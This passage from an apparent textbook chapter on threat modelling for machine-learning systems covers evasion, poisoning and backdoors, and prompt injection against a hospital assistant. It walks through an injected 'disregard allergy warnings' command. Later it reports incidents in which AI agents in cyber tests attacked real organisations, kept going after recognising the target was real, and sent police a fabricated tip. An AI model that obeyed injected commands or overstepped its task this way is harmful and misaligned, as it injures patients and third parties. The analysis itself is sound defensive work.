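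*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) tells reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data and the company that supplied them. Reviewers then ask how they would notice the compromise, whether they could trace bad data to its source, and whether they could return to an earlier model. Taken literally, the assumption would rule out training on any data, but it is a good way to expose missing checks.

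### STRIDE

To answer the second question, Microsoft's engineers used a list of six threat types whose initials spell STRIDE. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts the list to AI systems, mainly language models, and tries it on one chatbot.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example in the stop-sign vehicle | Adaptation by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A false server sends the car new weights | A false model service collects what users type |
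| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder deletes boxes from the labels | Poisoned data or a poisoned model |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An annotator denies deleting boxes, and there is no log | Nobody can trace an output to its source |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A thief copies the weights | Repeated queries reveal training data |
| Denial of service | Availability | False signs fill the object database | Costly inputs use up computing power |
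| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A supplier who may only add images gains access to the labels | A user gets a model to ignore its safety rules |

According to Hernan and colleagues, all six threats apply to processes. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors to spoofing and repudiation. If the brakes count as an interactor, the diagram above has 5 processes, 5 data stores, 17 flows and 6 interactors, which gives

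5 × 6 + 5 × 3 + 17 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 108 threats to consider

Most will take a few seconds, and Hernan and colleagues advise spending more time on flows that cross a trust boundary.

Putting stickers on a stop sign to fool a model has no obvious place in the last column of the table, where tampering means poisoning. Marshall and colleagues compare such an attack to elevation of privilege, because the attacker controls the model's answer. One could also call it tampering with the flow from the road to the camera. The label matters little as long as somebody notices the threat, but a team that used only the adapted list might miss it.

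### Attacks that exploit learning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It describes three main families of attack on models that classify or predict.

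In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the trained model's input, for example by putting stickers on a sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with the training data or the model itself. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so ordinary tests usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark on a sign. If no test image contains the mark, the test score stays normal.

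The third family, privacy attacks, includes attempts to recover training data or to work out whether it contained a particular person's record. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was used could be enough to reveal their diagnosis. Privacy attacks also include model extraction, in which the attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy that behaves much like it. Extraction is often a step towards evasion, because the attacker can search the copy for weaknesses in private.

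Vassilev and colleagues identify three defences against evasion that have held up best: training on adversarially altered examples, combining predictions over randomly perturbed copies of an input, and formal verification. Each reduces accuracy or requires more computing power, and none fully prevents evasion.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It arranges techniques by their role in an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact, and includes case studies. This sequence is the main thing ATLAS offers beyond the NIST taxonomy. For example, before putting stickers on a road sign to fool a car, an attacker may have to find out what kind of detector the car uses, obtain a similar one and test designs on it. A defender could make any of these steps harder. ATLAS does not explain how to assess a particular system, as Tsafac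 Nkombong and Schwarz point out, so engineers still need their own procedure.

### The stop-sign detector

The table below applies the second and third questions to the diagram. The safeguards are illustrative.

| Asset | Attacker's access and knowledge | Threat | Existing safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Anyone on foot, with no knowledge of the detector | Removes, covers or tilts the sign | Map of signs | The 1 sign in 50 that the map lacks |
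| Stop sign | Anyone on foot who has practised on a public detector | Stickers hide the sign from the detector | Map; the object database remembers signs | Unmapped signs, if the stickers work for the whole approach |
| Clear road | The same | A poster passes for a stop sign | The map shows no junction | Roadworks, where the map is out of date |
| Training images | A supplier, or somebody who can add to its collection | Backdoor triggered by a mark on the sign | Random checks of images | A few bad images among many |
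| Labels | An annotator | Omits boxes for one kind of sign | A second person labels a random sample | Omissions in rare conditions |
| Starting weights | The truck model's maker, or an intruder there | Backdoor that survives further training | Digital signature on the file | A file that was already bad when its maker signed it |
| Finished weights | Anyone who owns or steals a car | Copies the model | Encryption | A close imitation built from the model's answers |
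| Privacy of people in the images | Anyone who can query or copy the model | Works out whose pictures the developers used | Blurred faces and number plates | Recognisable clothes or places |
| Software updates | An intruder in the maker's network, with no knowledge of machine learning | Replaces the weights in every car | Signed updates | Theft of the signing key |

The random check in the fourth row can easily miss a small attack. If an attacker slips 50 bad images into a collection of 100,000, an auditor who inspects 1,000 at random has only a 39 percent chance of drawing at least one, and must then recognise it as bad. Checking each supplier's access and records would help more than slightly enlarging the sample.

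The threat in the last row may be the most serious, although it involves no attack on learning, because one intruder could affect the entire fleet, whereas stickers affect only one junction. Marshall and colleagues similarly call conventional security more important than ever.

### How the assumed attacker changes the answer

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about a model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and may only be able to query it. Grey-box attackers are in between. Whether stickers can fool a detector depends on which of these attackers engineers assume.

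*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested black-box attacks on four recent cars from popular brands. The researchers used three published methods and two public detectors to design stickers for stop signs and speed limit signs, then drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and design, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the methods.

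The average success rate of 6.7 percent understates the risk for the maker of the car that failed, because two of the six designs for stop signs worked on it. An attacker who chose one of the six at random would have a one in three chance of success, but an attacker who rented the car first could try them all and keep one that worked. Three successes in three runs is little evidence, and the true success rate of such a design could plausibly be as low as 37 percent, though that is still more than five times the average. On the only other car that recognised stop signs, all six designs failed.

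Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even after the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, stickers must work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the stickers have an independent 90 percent chance of working at each. They hide the sign for the whole approach with a probability of

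0.9¹⁰ = 35%

If a system remembers the signs it detects, a false sign needs to be detected only once. With a 10 percent chance of detection at each of ten moments, the attack succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Memory therefore protects against attacks that hide real signs but makes false signs more dangerous. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with apparent success rates of 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even for a white-box attacker.

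They suggest that memory may be a major reason so few attacks worked on the real cars. Their results for stop signs do not support this, because the car that the stickers fooled had the memory and the car that withstood every design did not.

### Starting from assets or from attacks

A team can take attacks from a list such as ATLAS and ask how each could happen to its product. Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* for starting from the assets instead. They object that a team working from attacks has to re-examine the product for each one and needs to see inside parts that other companies made.

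In this method, engineers list assets such as the training data and the weights, then record what an attacker could do to each, such as reading, changing or adding to it. For a part they cannot inspect, such as the truck model's weights, they write down what they assume and why, perhaps citing the maker's reputation or records of how the file was made. Separately, they list the capabilities each known attack requires. A backdoor, for example, requires someone to add training data and someone to present the trigger to the model. When a new attack appears, the engineers compare the capabilities it requires with their existing record of what an attacker could do.

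For the stop-sign detector, the record would show that a supplier can add images and that anyone can mark a sign, so a backdoor is possible. The published procedure checks only whether each capability an attack needs appears somewhere on the record, so it could combine the capabilities of two people who have never met. The conclusion still holds here because the supplier can also mark a sign, but the procedure would exaggerate the threat to a camera inside a locked factory that the supplier can't enter. The researchers do advise engineers to consider attackers with different levels of access separately.

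Starting from assets still requires a list of attacks. Engineers may identify some risks, such as data theft, from the record alone, but they can match it only against attacks that somebody has described. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept that the two approaches complement each other, but their case study of a system that answers questions from company documents does not compare them. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* also begins with what needs protection. Starting from assets seems better for a vehicle built largely from other companies' data and models, with ATLAS used to check for omissions.

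### What attackers do in practice

Many documented attacks are simple. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a service that checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of others to try to claim unemployment benefits. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had been unsure about. They found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it by, for example, cropping and blurring.

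The documented cases of data poisoning needed little expertise. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day, spammers sent Gmail millions of emails to mislead its filter, and somebody submitted altered samples of ransomware to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. A stop-sign detector with fixed weights does not have this weakness, but would gain it if its maker retrained it on recordings from customers' cars.

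Critics conclude that many researchers study the wrong kind of attacker. Many of the attacks they study use gradients, which are calculated from a model's weights and show which small changes to an input would most alter the output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally cannot query. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from ATLAS, and argues that some were carried out by academics without malice or would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

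However, the evidence from the fraudulent sites covers only pages that had left the detector unsure. It would not include an attack good enough to make the detector confident in the wrong answer.

Attackers may also succeed without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best, although it assumes this rather than testing it. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that real attackers have to defeat a whole system, which is harder than defeating a model alone, but do not have to make their changes invisible. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that research often assumes attackers have an unrealistic number of queries or share of the training data, but that all six types of attack it studied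 could apply in practice.

An attacker's access also depends on the product. The operator of a network can keep strangers from querying its intrusion detector, but a carmaker sells its detector to the public. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Someone who could feed images directly to the detector from a scrapped car, at 30 a second, could make 1,000 queries in about half a minute.

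The critics are right that easy attacks should be addressed first. Anyone who wants to cause a crash can take a stop sign down, and no improvement to the detector will help. The map protects against both missing and stickered signs, so it is a better first defence than a detector hardened against stickers alone. Stickers are still a separate threat because human drivers would see the sign and stop, so weeks might pass before anyone reports the tampering.

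### From accident to target

By accident, a condition with error rate eᵢ adds to the average error only in proportion to its share pᵢ of the cases. An attacker who can bring about any condition in some set A will choose the worst one:

E(attack) = max eᵢ, for i in A

The share pᵢ drops out because an attacker can choose the condition. Suppose a sign is tilted on 1 approach in 100,000, and the detector misses 90 percent of tilted signs because its training images had none. A vehicle that passes 20 signs a day would miss a tilted one about once in 15 years, so developers who rank gaps by frequency would address this one last. If somebody tilts a sign deliberately and 100 of these vehicles pass it that day, about 90 will miss it.

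An attacker can weaken redundancy in the same way. The earlier estimate that one sign in 5,000 is missed by both the map and the detector assumed independent errors, but an attacker can choose a sign too new to be on the map and add stickers that make the detector miss it.

Engineers therefore cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from accident records or from a long period without an attack. The rule that n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones, but an attacker may start only when somebody publishes a working design, and may then use it at many junctions at once. Engineers can instead rank threats by the money, skill and access each one requires, the attacker's risk of being caught, and what the attacker would gain.

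The hazard analysis is still a good source of threats. For every condition that makes the detector fail, engineers can ask who could create it on purpose and how easily. Fog is hard to produce at a junction, but anyone with a spanner can tilt a sign. Developers may therefore need to collect new training images of tilted signs before images of fog, even if the hazard analysis alone would have put fog first.

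## Threat modelling for language models and agents that use tools

A large language model is a learned component that takes in text and produces more text. The text it takes in can give it a new task, whereas stickers on a stop sign can make a detector give a wrong answer but not change its task. A hospital might use a large language model to answer questions about patients. If the hospital also connects the model to tools, such as programs that look up records or order scans, it has built an agent, a system in which the model's output determines which programs run.

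Conventional software keeps instructions apart from data. A pharmacy program can store the sentence "ignore the patient's allergies" in a notes field without acting on it. A language model receives its developers' instructions, the user's question and any documents the system looks up as a single stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates commands from information. An attacker can therefore write a command into text that the model will process, which is known as prompt injection. The attacker can enter the command as a user (direct injection) or hide it in a web page, document or other source that the system consults (indirect injection).

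Tools and memory make the consequences of prompt injection worse. A model without tools can only produce a bad answer, which does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may carry out the harmful action itself. If the agent also saves the injected text to its memory, that text can affect later conversations in which the attacker takes no part.

Engineers cannot list the possible inputs either. The six features of the stop-sign images gave 1,728 combinations, but there are 10⁸⁰ ways to write 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many to test, and engineers cannot group them by a short list of features such as rain and fog. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that the same input can also produce different outputs. If a question leads to a dangerous answer one time in 100,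 a tester who asks it once has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### The healthcare assistant

Two papers from March 2026 use the same example, an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It is a representative design, not a product in use. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides the assistant into five components. A web application takes in questions, a healthcare platform holds patient records, and external resources include translation services and medical knowledge bases. An orchestrator plans the steps, calls the tools and stores intermediate results, and a language model writes the answer.

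Nagaraja and Bahsi define eight trust boundaries, for users, the healthcare platform, external resources, the orchestrator, exchanges with the language model, external communication, model management and data logging. They apply STRIDE to each element of the system and sort the threats into three families. Conventional threats target the infrastructure, adversarial threats target the model, and conversational threats work through the model's input.

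| Element | STRIDE threat | Example | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Spoofing | An intruder uses a nurse's stolen login | Conventional |
| Link from web application to orchestrator | Tampering | An eavesdropper changes the name of a drug | Conventional |
| Language model | Tampering | A supplier plants false examples in the training data | Adversarial |
| Language model | Information disclosure | Repeated questions reveal a patient's details from the training data | Adversarial |
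| Orchestrator | Elevation of privilege | Text in a web page triggers a scan that only a doctor may order | Conversational |
| Orchestrator | Denial of service | A prompt starts an endless series of tool calls | Conversational |

The researchers looked for threats using MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and a top-ten list for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP ranks prompt injection first on that list. It also publishes a list for agents, which includes tool misuse and memory poisoning. All three are mainly useful for checking whether a threat model has missed anything.

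Nagaraja and Bahsi examine data that cross a trust boundary but treat flows inside a boundary as secure, because the components on either end trust each other. This assumption is risky for a language model. Text from an outside website is no safer once the orchestrator has stored it, and the orchestrator may pass it to the model several steps later. Engineers would do better to track who wrote each piece of text, wherever it is now.

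### From a poisoned entry to the wrong drug

An attack tree resembles a fault tree, with the attacker's goal at the top. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and blocking access to them. They divide each path into preconditions, execution and final impact. The path below combines two of their examples, with some details added:

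1. The assistant consults an outside medical knowledge base, and nobody checks its entries for hidden instructions.
2. An attacker adds a command to an entry on penicillin, telling the model to disregard allergy warnings.
3. A clinician asks the assistant how to treat a patient's infection.
4. The orchestrator retrieves the entry and puts it in the prompt, together with the patient's record.
5. The model follows the command and recommends penicillin, although the record lists an allergy.
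6. The clinician prescribes it, and the patient has a severe reaction.

Stronger passwords would not help, because the attacker never logs in to the hospital's system. The path also shows where a defence would be most useful. Other attacks also depend on the unchecked knowledge base in step 1, such as an entry that gives a false dose. Between steps 5 and 6, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the recommended drug with the patient's recorded allergies. Text in the prompt cannot change that comparison if the code takes the allergies directly from the record and not from the model's summary. The comparison would also catch the same mistake if the model made it without an attack.

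### Where the scores come from

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply them. For interference with medical procedures, they get:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's details affect another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

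The researchers made these judgements themselves and have not yet asked clinicians and security experts to validate them. Some ratings are debatable even on the researchers' own scale. The scale reserves an impact of 5 for life-threatening harm, and penicillin can kill an allergic patient, so corrupted medication advice should arguably be rated 20 as well.

The likelihood ratings reflect the easiest path, which for misdiagnosis is direct prompt injection. Misdiagnosis is rated 4 because anyone with access to the assistant can try this attack without medical knowledge. But patients who type in a malicious prompt mainly endanger themselves. To harm someone else, an attacker needs access to that person's account or to a source the assistant uses to answer other people's questions. Both are harder to get, so the rating overstates the likelihood of harm to others.

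*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) replaces these ratings with numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for software flaws. For each step in a path, the researchers find a publicly recorded flaw in other software that resembles it and borrow its exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors stand for how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. An easy attack over the internet that needs no privileges and no user action scores

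8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The tree takes the highest score where the attacker can choose between routes and the lowest where every step is necessary, since the hardest step limits the attacker. The prompt-injection path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for impact and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10.

Many of the other paths also score about 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most start from the internet and that each goal has one kind of severe impact. They use the scores mainly to compare defences. But the impact figure is 3.60 for all three goals, so the score cannot rank a patient's death above a leaked record or a temporary outage.

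The method can also perversely lower a path's score when attackers gain new options. It sets the complexity of the injection step by a majority vote among the ways of gaining control of the prompt. Four of the five ways are easy and one is hard, so the injection counts as easy. If attackers found three more hard ways, the vote would be tied. The method treats a tie as hard, so the path's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22, even though the four easy ways would still be available.

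CVSS exploitability describes how hard a flaw is to exploit, not how often anyone will try. The trees are more useful than the numbers because engineers can check whether each step is possible in their own system and which defence would stop it.

### Ranking by impact or by the product

For systems on a massive scale, Microsoft rejects the usual practice of multiplying likelihood by impact. It advises prioritising threats by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. It argues that a low likelihood is falsely reassuring, because a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur "thousands of times per day" worldwide.

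Suppose many hospitals share the healthcare assistant and it gives 2 million answers a day. It recommends a fatal dose in one answer in a million, or twice a day, and gets the date of an appointment wrong in one answer in 50. On scales from 1 to 5, a team might rate the fatal dose 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, a product of 5, and the wrong date 5 and 2, a product of 10. If the team ranked risks by these products, it would fix the dates before the fatal doses.

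The mistake was in the likelihood rating, not the multiplication. The team rated the likelihood of a fatal dose in a single answer, when it should have counted the answers that all the hospitals receive. Two fatal recommendations a day would merit a likelihood of 5, which brings the product to 25. A product that uses the expected number of events therefore already accounts for scale, and it distinguishes this case from a single hospital with 2,000 answers a day, which would see a fatal recommendation about once in 500 days. Microsoft's rule gives both cases the same priority, which is reasonable for a fatal error but doesn't help decide which system to fix first.

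Ranking by impact is more convincing when nobody can estimate the likelihood, as with a new kind of attack. However, many threats to a hospital have a severe impact, and this rule does not order them. It ranks the four risks in the table above in the same order as the product does, except that corrupted medication advice and unauthorised procedures tie. A sensible compromise is to require a plan for every severe threat, whatever its likelihood, and to use expected numbers to decide which plan to carry out first.

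Microsoft suggests that rare, severe failures may rely on human review, while frequent ones need automatic controls. This advice also needs a qualification, because people can review a rare failure only if something brings it to their attention. Suppose software flags risky recommendations for pharmacists and wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000. The pharmacists would have to check about 2,000 false alarms a day to find two fatal doses. At three minutes each, this would take 100 hours a day. In this case the rare failure needs an automatic control, such as a maximum dose for each drug.

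### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm without being attacked if its designers are wrong about what it can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises that test how well its Claude models can break into computers. Each model had to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional network. The models were told in the prompt that the network was a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises, the machines were connected to the internet.

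Models in these exercises gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target but could reach the real company, where it obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of customer or business data in a live database.

The instruction to find the data set no limits on where to look, so it was safe only if nothing real was within reach. The designers relied on this environment assumption without testing it. They also wrote it into the prompt, which gave the model the same false information about its surroundings. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Trying to load an outside web page from each test machine might have been enough.

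But correctly understanding the situation would not always have prevented harm. In all four runs against that company, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. A newer research model stopped once its reasoning reached the same conclusion. A third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, after its reasoning had settled on the wrong conclusion that the internet was simulated.

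In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September after Anthropic found a fourth incident, gave more weight to the models' behaviour. It identified a tendency to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Disconnecting the machines removes the immediate danger but corrects neither of these.

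The three incidents reported in July involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Many of those runs may have had no internet connection, so this is not the rate at which connected agents cause harm. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tasks differed, so comparing the two rates does not measure the effect of internet access. However, the UK tests show that an agent can cause such harm without a false belief about its internet access.

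A false assumption can also concern the effects of an action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the model filled in with an invented sighting and submitted.

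The task was safe only if performing an example on a real page had no effect outside the test. Anthropic had partly recognised the danger. Its instructions banned logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. A list of bans works like the permissive mode of an operational design domain, which allows anything the designers forgot to exclude. A restrictive version would have let the model read pages and submit only the forms on an approved list.

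The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic describes the cases in its October report as having minimal real-world impact. But the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. Developers who rely on an assumption about what an agent can affect therefore need a way to detect when it is false, such as an alert for any message that leaves the test.

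### Limiting what an agent can do

Designers can limit the damage from both attacks and accidents without relying on the model to behave correctly. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of the system gets only the access its task requires. The healthcare assistant might be able to read one patient's record during one consultation but unable to order a scan. A successful injection could then expose one record instead of thousands. Least privilege does little against the penicillin attack, because the harm comes through the assistant's advice, and the assistant has to be able to give advice to do its job.

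Designers can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. This works only if the person has the time and information to judge. A clinician who sees only "Approve penicillin?" may click yes, but is more likely to stop if the prompt also shows the recorded allergy. Nagaraja and Bahsi put approval in their highest cost category because of the staff it requires. Reviewers may also miss the occasional harmful request, since the NTSB's review of automated driving found that people notice failures less often when they are rare.

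Separating untrusted text addresses prompt injection more directly. The simplest method marks outside text as information rather than instructions, but the marks are only more text, and the model may still follow a command inside them. A stricter design uses one model without tools to read the outside text and pass on only values in a fixed format, such as a drug name and a dose. This keeps hidden commands from reaching the model that controls the tools. A false dose can still get through, so the hospital also has to check the facts it takes from outside.

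Microsoft recommends all these measures but gives no evidence of how well they work. Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate their effects with the scoring formula:

| Defences on the prompt-injection path | Exploitability | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Prompt filters and separation of untrusted text | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protected logins, devices and connections | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Both, plus a clinician's approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

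These figures come from putting assumptions into a formula, not from attacking a system. One assumption is that separating untrusted text raises the attack's complexity from low to high.

The third row is misleading for the penicillin attack. In the tree, every injection begins with control of the user's prompt, for instance through a stolen login. An attacker who edits an outside knowledge base doesn't need a login, so protecting logins would leave that path at 3.89. A hospital that trusted the table could spend most of its budget on access controls and still be exposed to this attack.

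In the last row, a clinician's approval appears to add no protection, because the score of a sequence depends only on its hardest step. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this way of scoring useful for avoiding duplicate spending, though they still recommend approval as a last resort. But if access controls stop half of all attacks and clinicians catch half of the rest, approval reduces the share of attacks that succeed from a half to a quarter without changing the score.

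Evidence from running systems is less clear, but it supports restricting access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken out of the company's sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did make use of several misconfigured sandboxes, but they did not compromise any outside system. Isolation therefore seems to work, provided that someone checks how the sandbox is configured.

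Anthropic has also added software that watches for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. According to Bot Mutiny, the new tooling blocked every case from the October report in Anthropic's tests. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew those cases when it built the tooling. Even blocking 20 out of 20 unfamiliar cases would leave open a miss rate of up to 14 percent.

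Better training can make a model harder to mislead. Anthropic reports that its model Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Training therefore cannot replace limits on what the agent can access.

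After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. Developers of an agent whose job is to use the web cannot do this, but they can let the agent read pages freely and require a person to approve anything it submits. That would have stopped the false murder tip if the approver had read it.

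## Keeping the analysis true after release

Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its assumptions about a test was false. The maker of any learned component can have the same problem after release, because an assumption can become false without anyone noticing. Paterson and colleagues note that a safety case holds only while its stated context holds. Engineers therefore need ways to monitor their assumptions and rules for when to repeat the analysis.

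### Watching the assumptions

The list of assumptions for the stop-sign detector has a column on how to tell if each one is false. After release, that column serves as a monitoring plan.

The fastest checks use only the input. Before the model runs, software can test whether a frame is too dark or blurred, or whether a sensor reading is missing. These checks give results immediately because they do not need the correct answer. However, they catch only problems that somebody has described, so a sharp, well-lit picture of a sign hanging from one bolt would pass.

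Engineers can also compare recent inputs with the training and test data. If 2 percent of the test images show signs at night, they would expect 40 night signs among the 2,000 signs that 100 vehicles pass in a day. If the vehicles report 600, the mismatch is obvious. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. If engineers test each of the 183 pairs of conditions every day, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they will get about nine false alarms a day. Some real differences are harmless because the detector performs equally well on both kinds of input. Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If a hospital changes its definition of sepsis, the same measurements from an infant may require a different answer.

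Engineers need correct answers to measure the error rate, and these arrive late. Suppose annotators label 100 approaches a day, two weeks after the cameras recorded them, and the detector's miss rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent. In 1,000 approaches, the engineers should see about 20 misses instead of 10. If they investigate whenever they see 16 or more, they have about an 85 percent chance of catching the change and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. But the two-week delay and ten days of labelling take 24 days, during which 100 vehicles pass 48,000 signs and miss about 480 more than they would have at the old rate.

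Outcomes recorded later can also mislead. If a sepsis alarm prompts a physician to give antibiotics and the infant never becomes ill, the alarm may look false in the record even if it was correct.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner. A vehicle can log each time it brakes hard or finds a mapped sign unusually late. Reports from people are useful too, but only if those people recognise what they have seen and know where to report it.

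NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its driverless cars and school buses, is a good guide to which records to keep. NHTSA asked which software version each car was running at the time of an incident, whether it was inside its operational design domain, when it requested remote help, and how Waymo first learned of the incident. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number that is easy to overlook but necessary for calculating a failure rate from the incident count.

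### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Fleet-wide statistics come too late to help a vehicle driving into fog, so the vehicle needs a detector that recognises when it has left its operational design domain. For a car restricted to freeways in daylight and good weather, the National Academies suggest combining GPS with cameras that measure light and detect fog or rain. Developers train such a detector on examples of every way they can think of that a vehicle could leave the domain, then set the detector's sensitivity.

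A vehicle can also encounter something new inside its domain, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when its developers collected their data. The National Academies therefore recommend a novelty detector for each learned component. They call the idea of collecting novel inputs for it "paradoxical", because developers who have pictures of a new object will usually train on them, and the object is then no longer new. Developers can instead leave every example of a known object, such as an electric scooter, out of the training data and test whether the detector flags it as unfamiliar.

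The resulting error rate is valid only if future novelties resemble the ones the developers held back, and the developers cannot check this before release. Domain detectors have a similar but milder problem, because kinds of weather are easier to list than kinds of unknown object.

Even a detector with good error rates can give mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 leaves the domain. The detector catches 99 percent of these trips but also raises an alarm on 2 percent of the others. In 100,000 trips, the results would be:

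| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip leaves the domain | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Trip stays inside | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The share of alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 1,998) = 4.7%

There are about 20 false alarms for each real one, which limits how the vehicle should respond. Stopping in its lane risks a rear-end collision each time. Stopping on every alarm makes sense only if continuing outside the domain is, on average, more than 20 times as harmful as a needless stop. If the vehicle asks a person instead, that person will get used to answering that everything is fine. Many alarms may also arrive at once, as Waymo's confirmation requests did during the San Francisco power cut.

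The false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.1 percent for half the alarms to be right. Developers could make the detector less sensitive, but then it would miss more departures. It is often better for the vehicle to respond in stages, first slowing down and looking again, as the National Academies advise, perhaps with brighter headlights. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent, 71 percent of double alarms would be right, and about 2 percent of departures would not trigger both alarms. The true share of correct double alarms would probably be lower, because a drop of water on the lens could cause a false alarm in both checks. Still, slowing slightly does little harm if the first alarm is false, and the vehicle can come to a full stop only if the second check confirms the alarm.

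Engineers can measure the false alarm rate soon after release, because almost every trip stays inside the domain. The 99 percent detection rate is much harder to confirm. If it is right, only 1 in about 98,000 trips without an alarm is a missed departure. Even if the detector catches only half of all departures, engineers would have to review about 6,000 trips without an alarm for a 95 percent chance of finding a missed departure. They could save effort by choosing trips based on records that the detector does not use, such as fog reports from weather stations.

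### When to repeat the analysis

Engineers can often see in advance that a change will put an assumption in doubt. The table lists changes and events that should trigger a new analysis.

| Trigger | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
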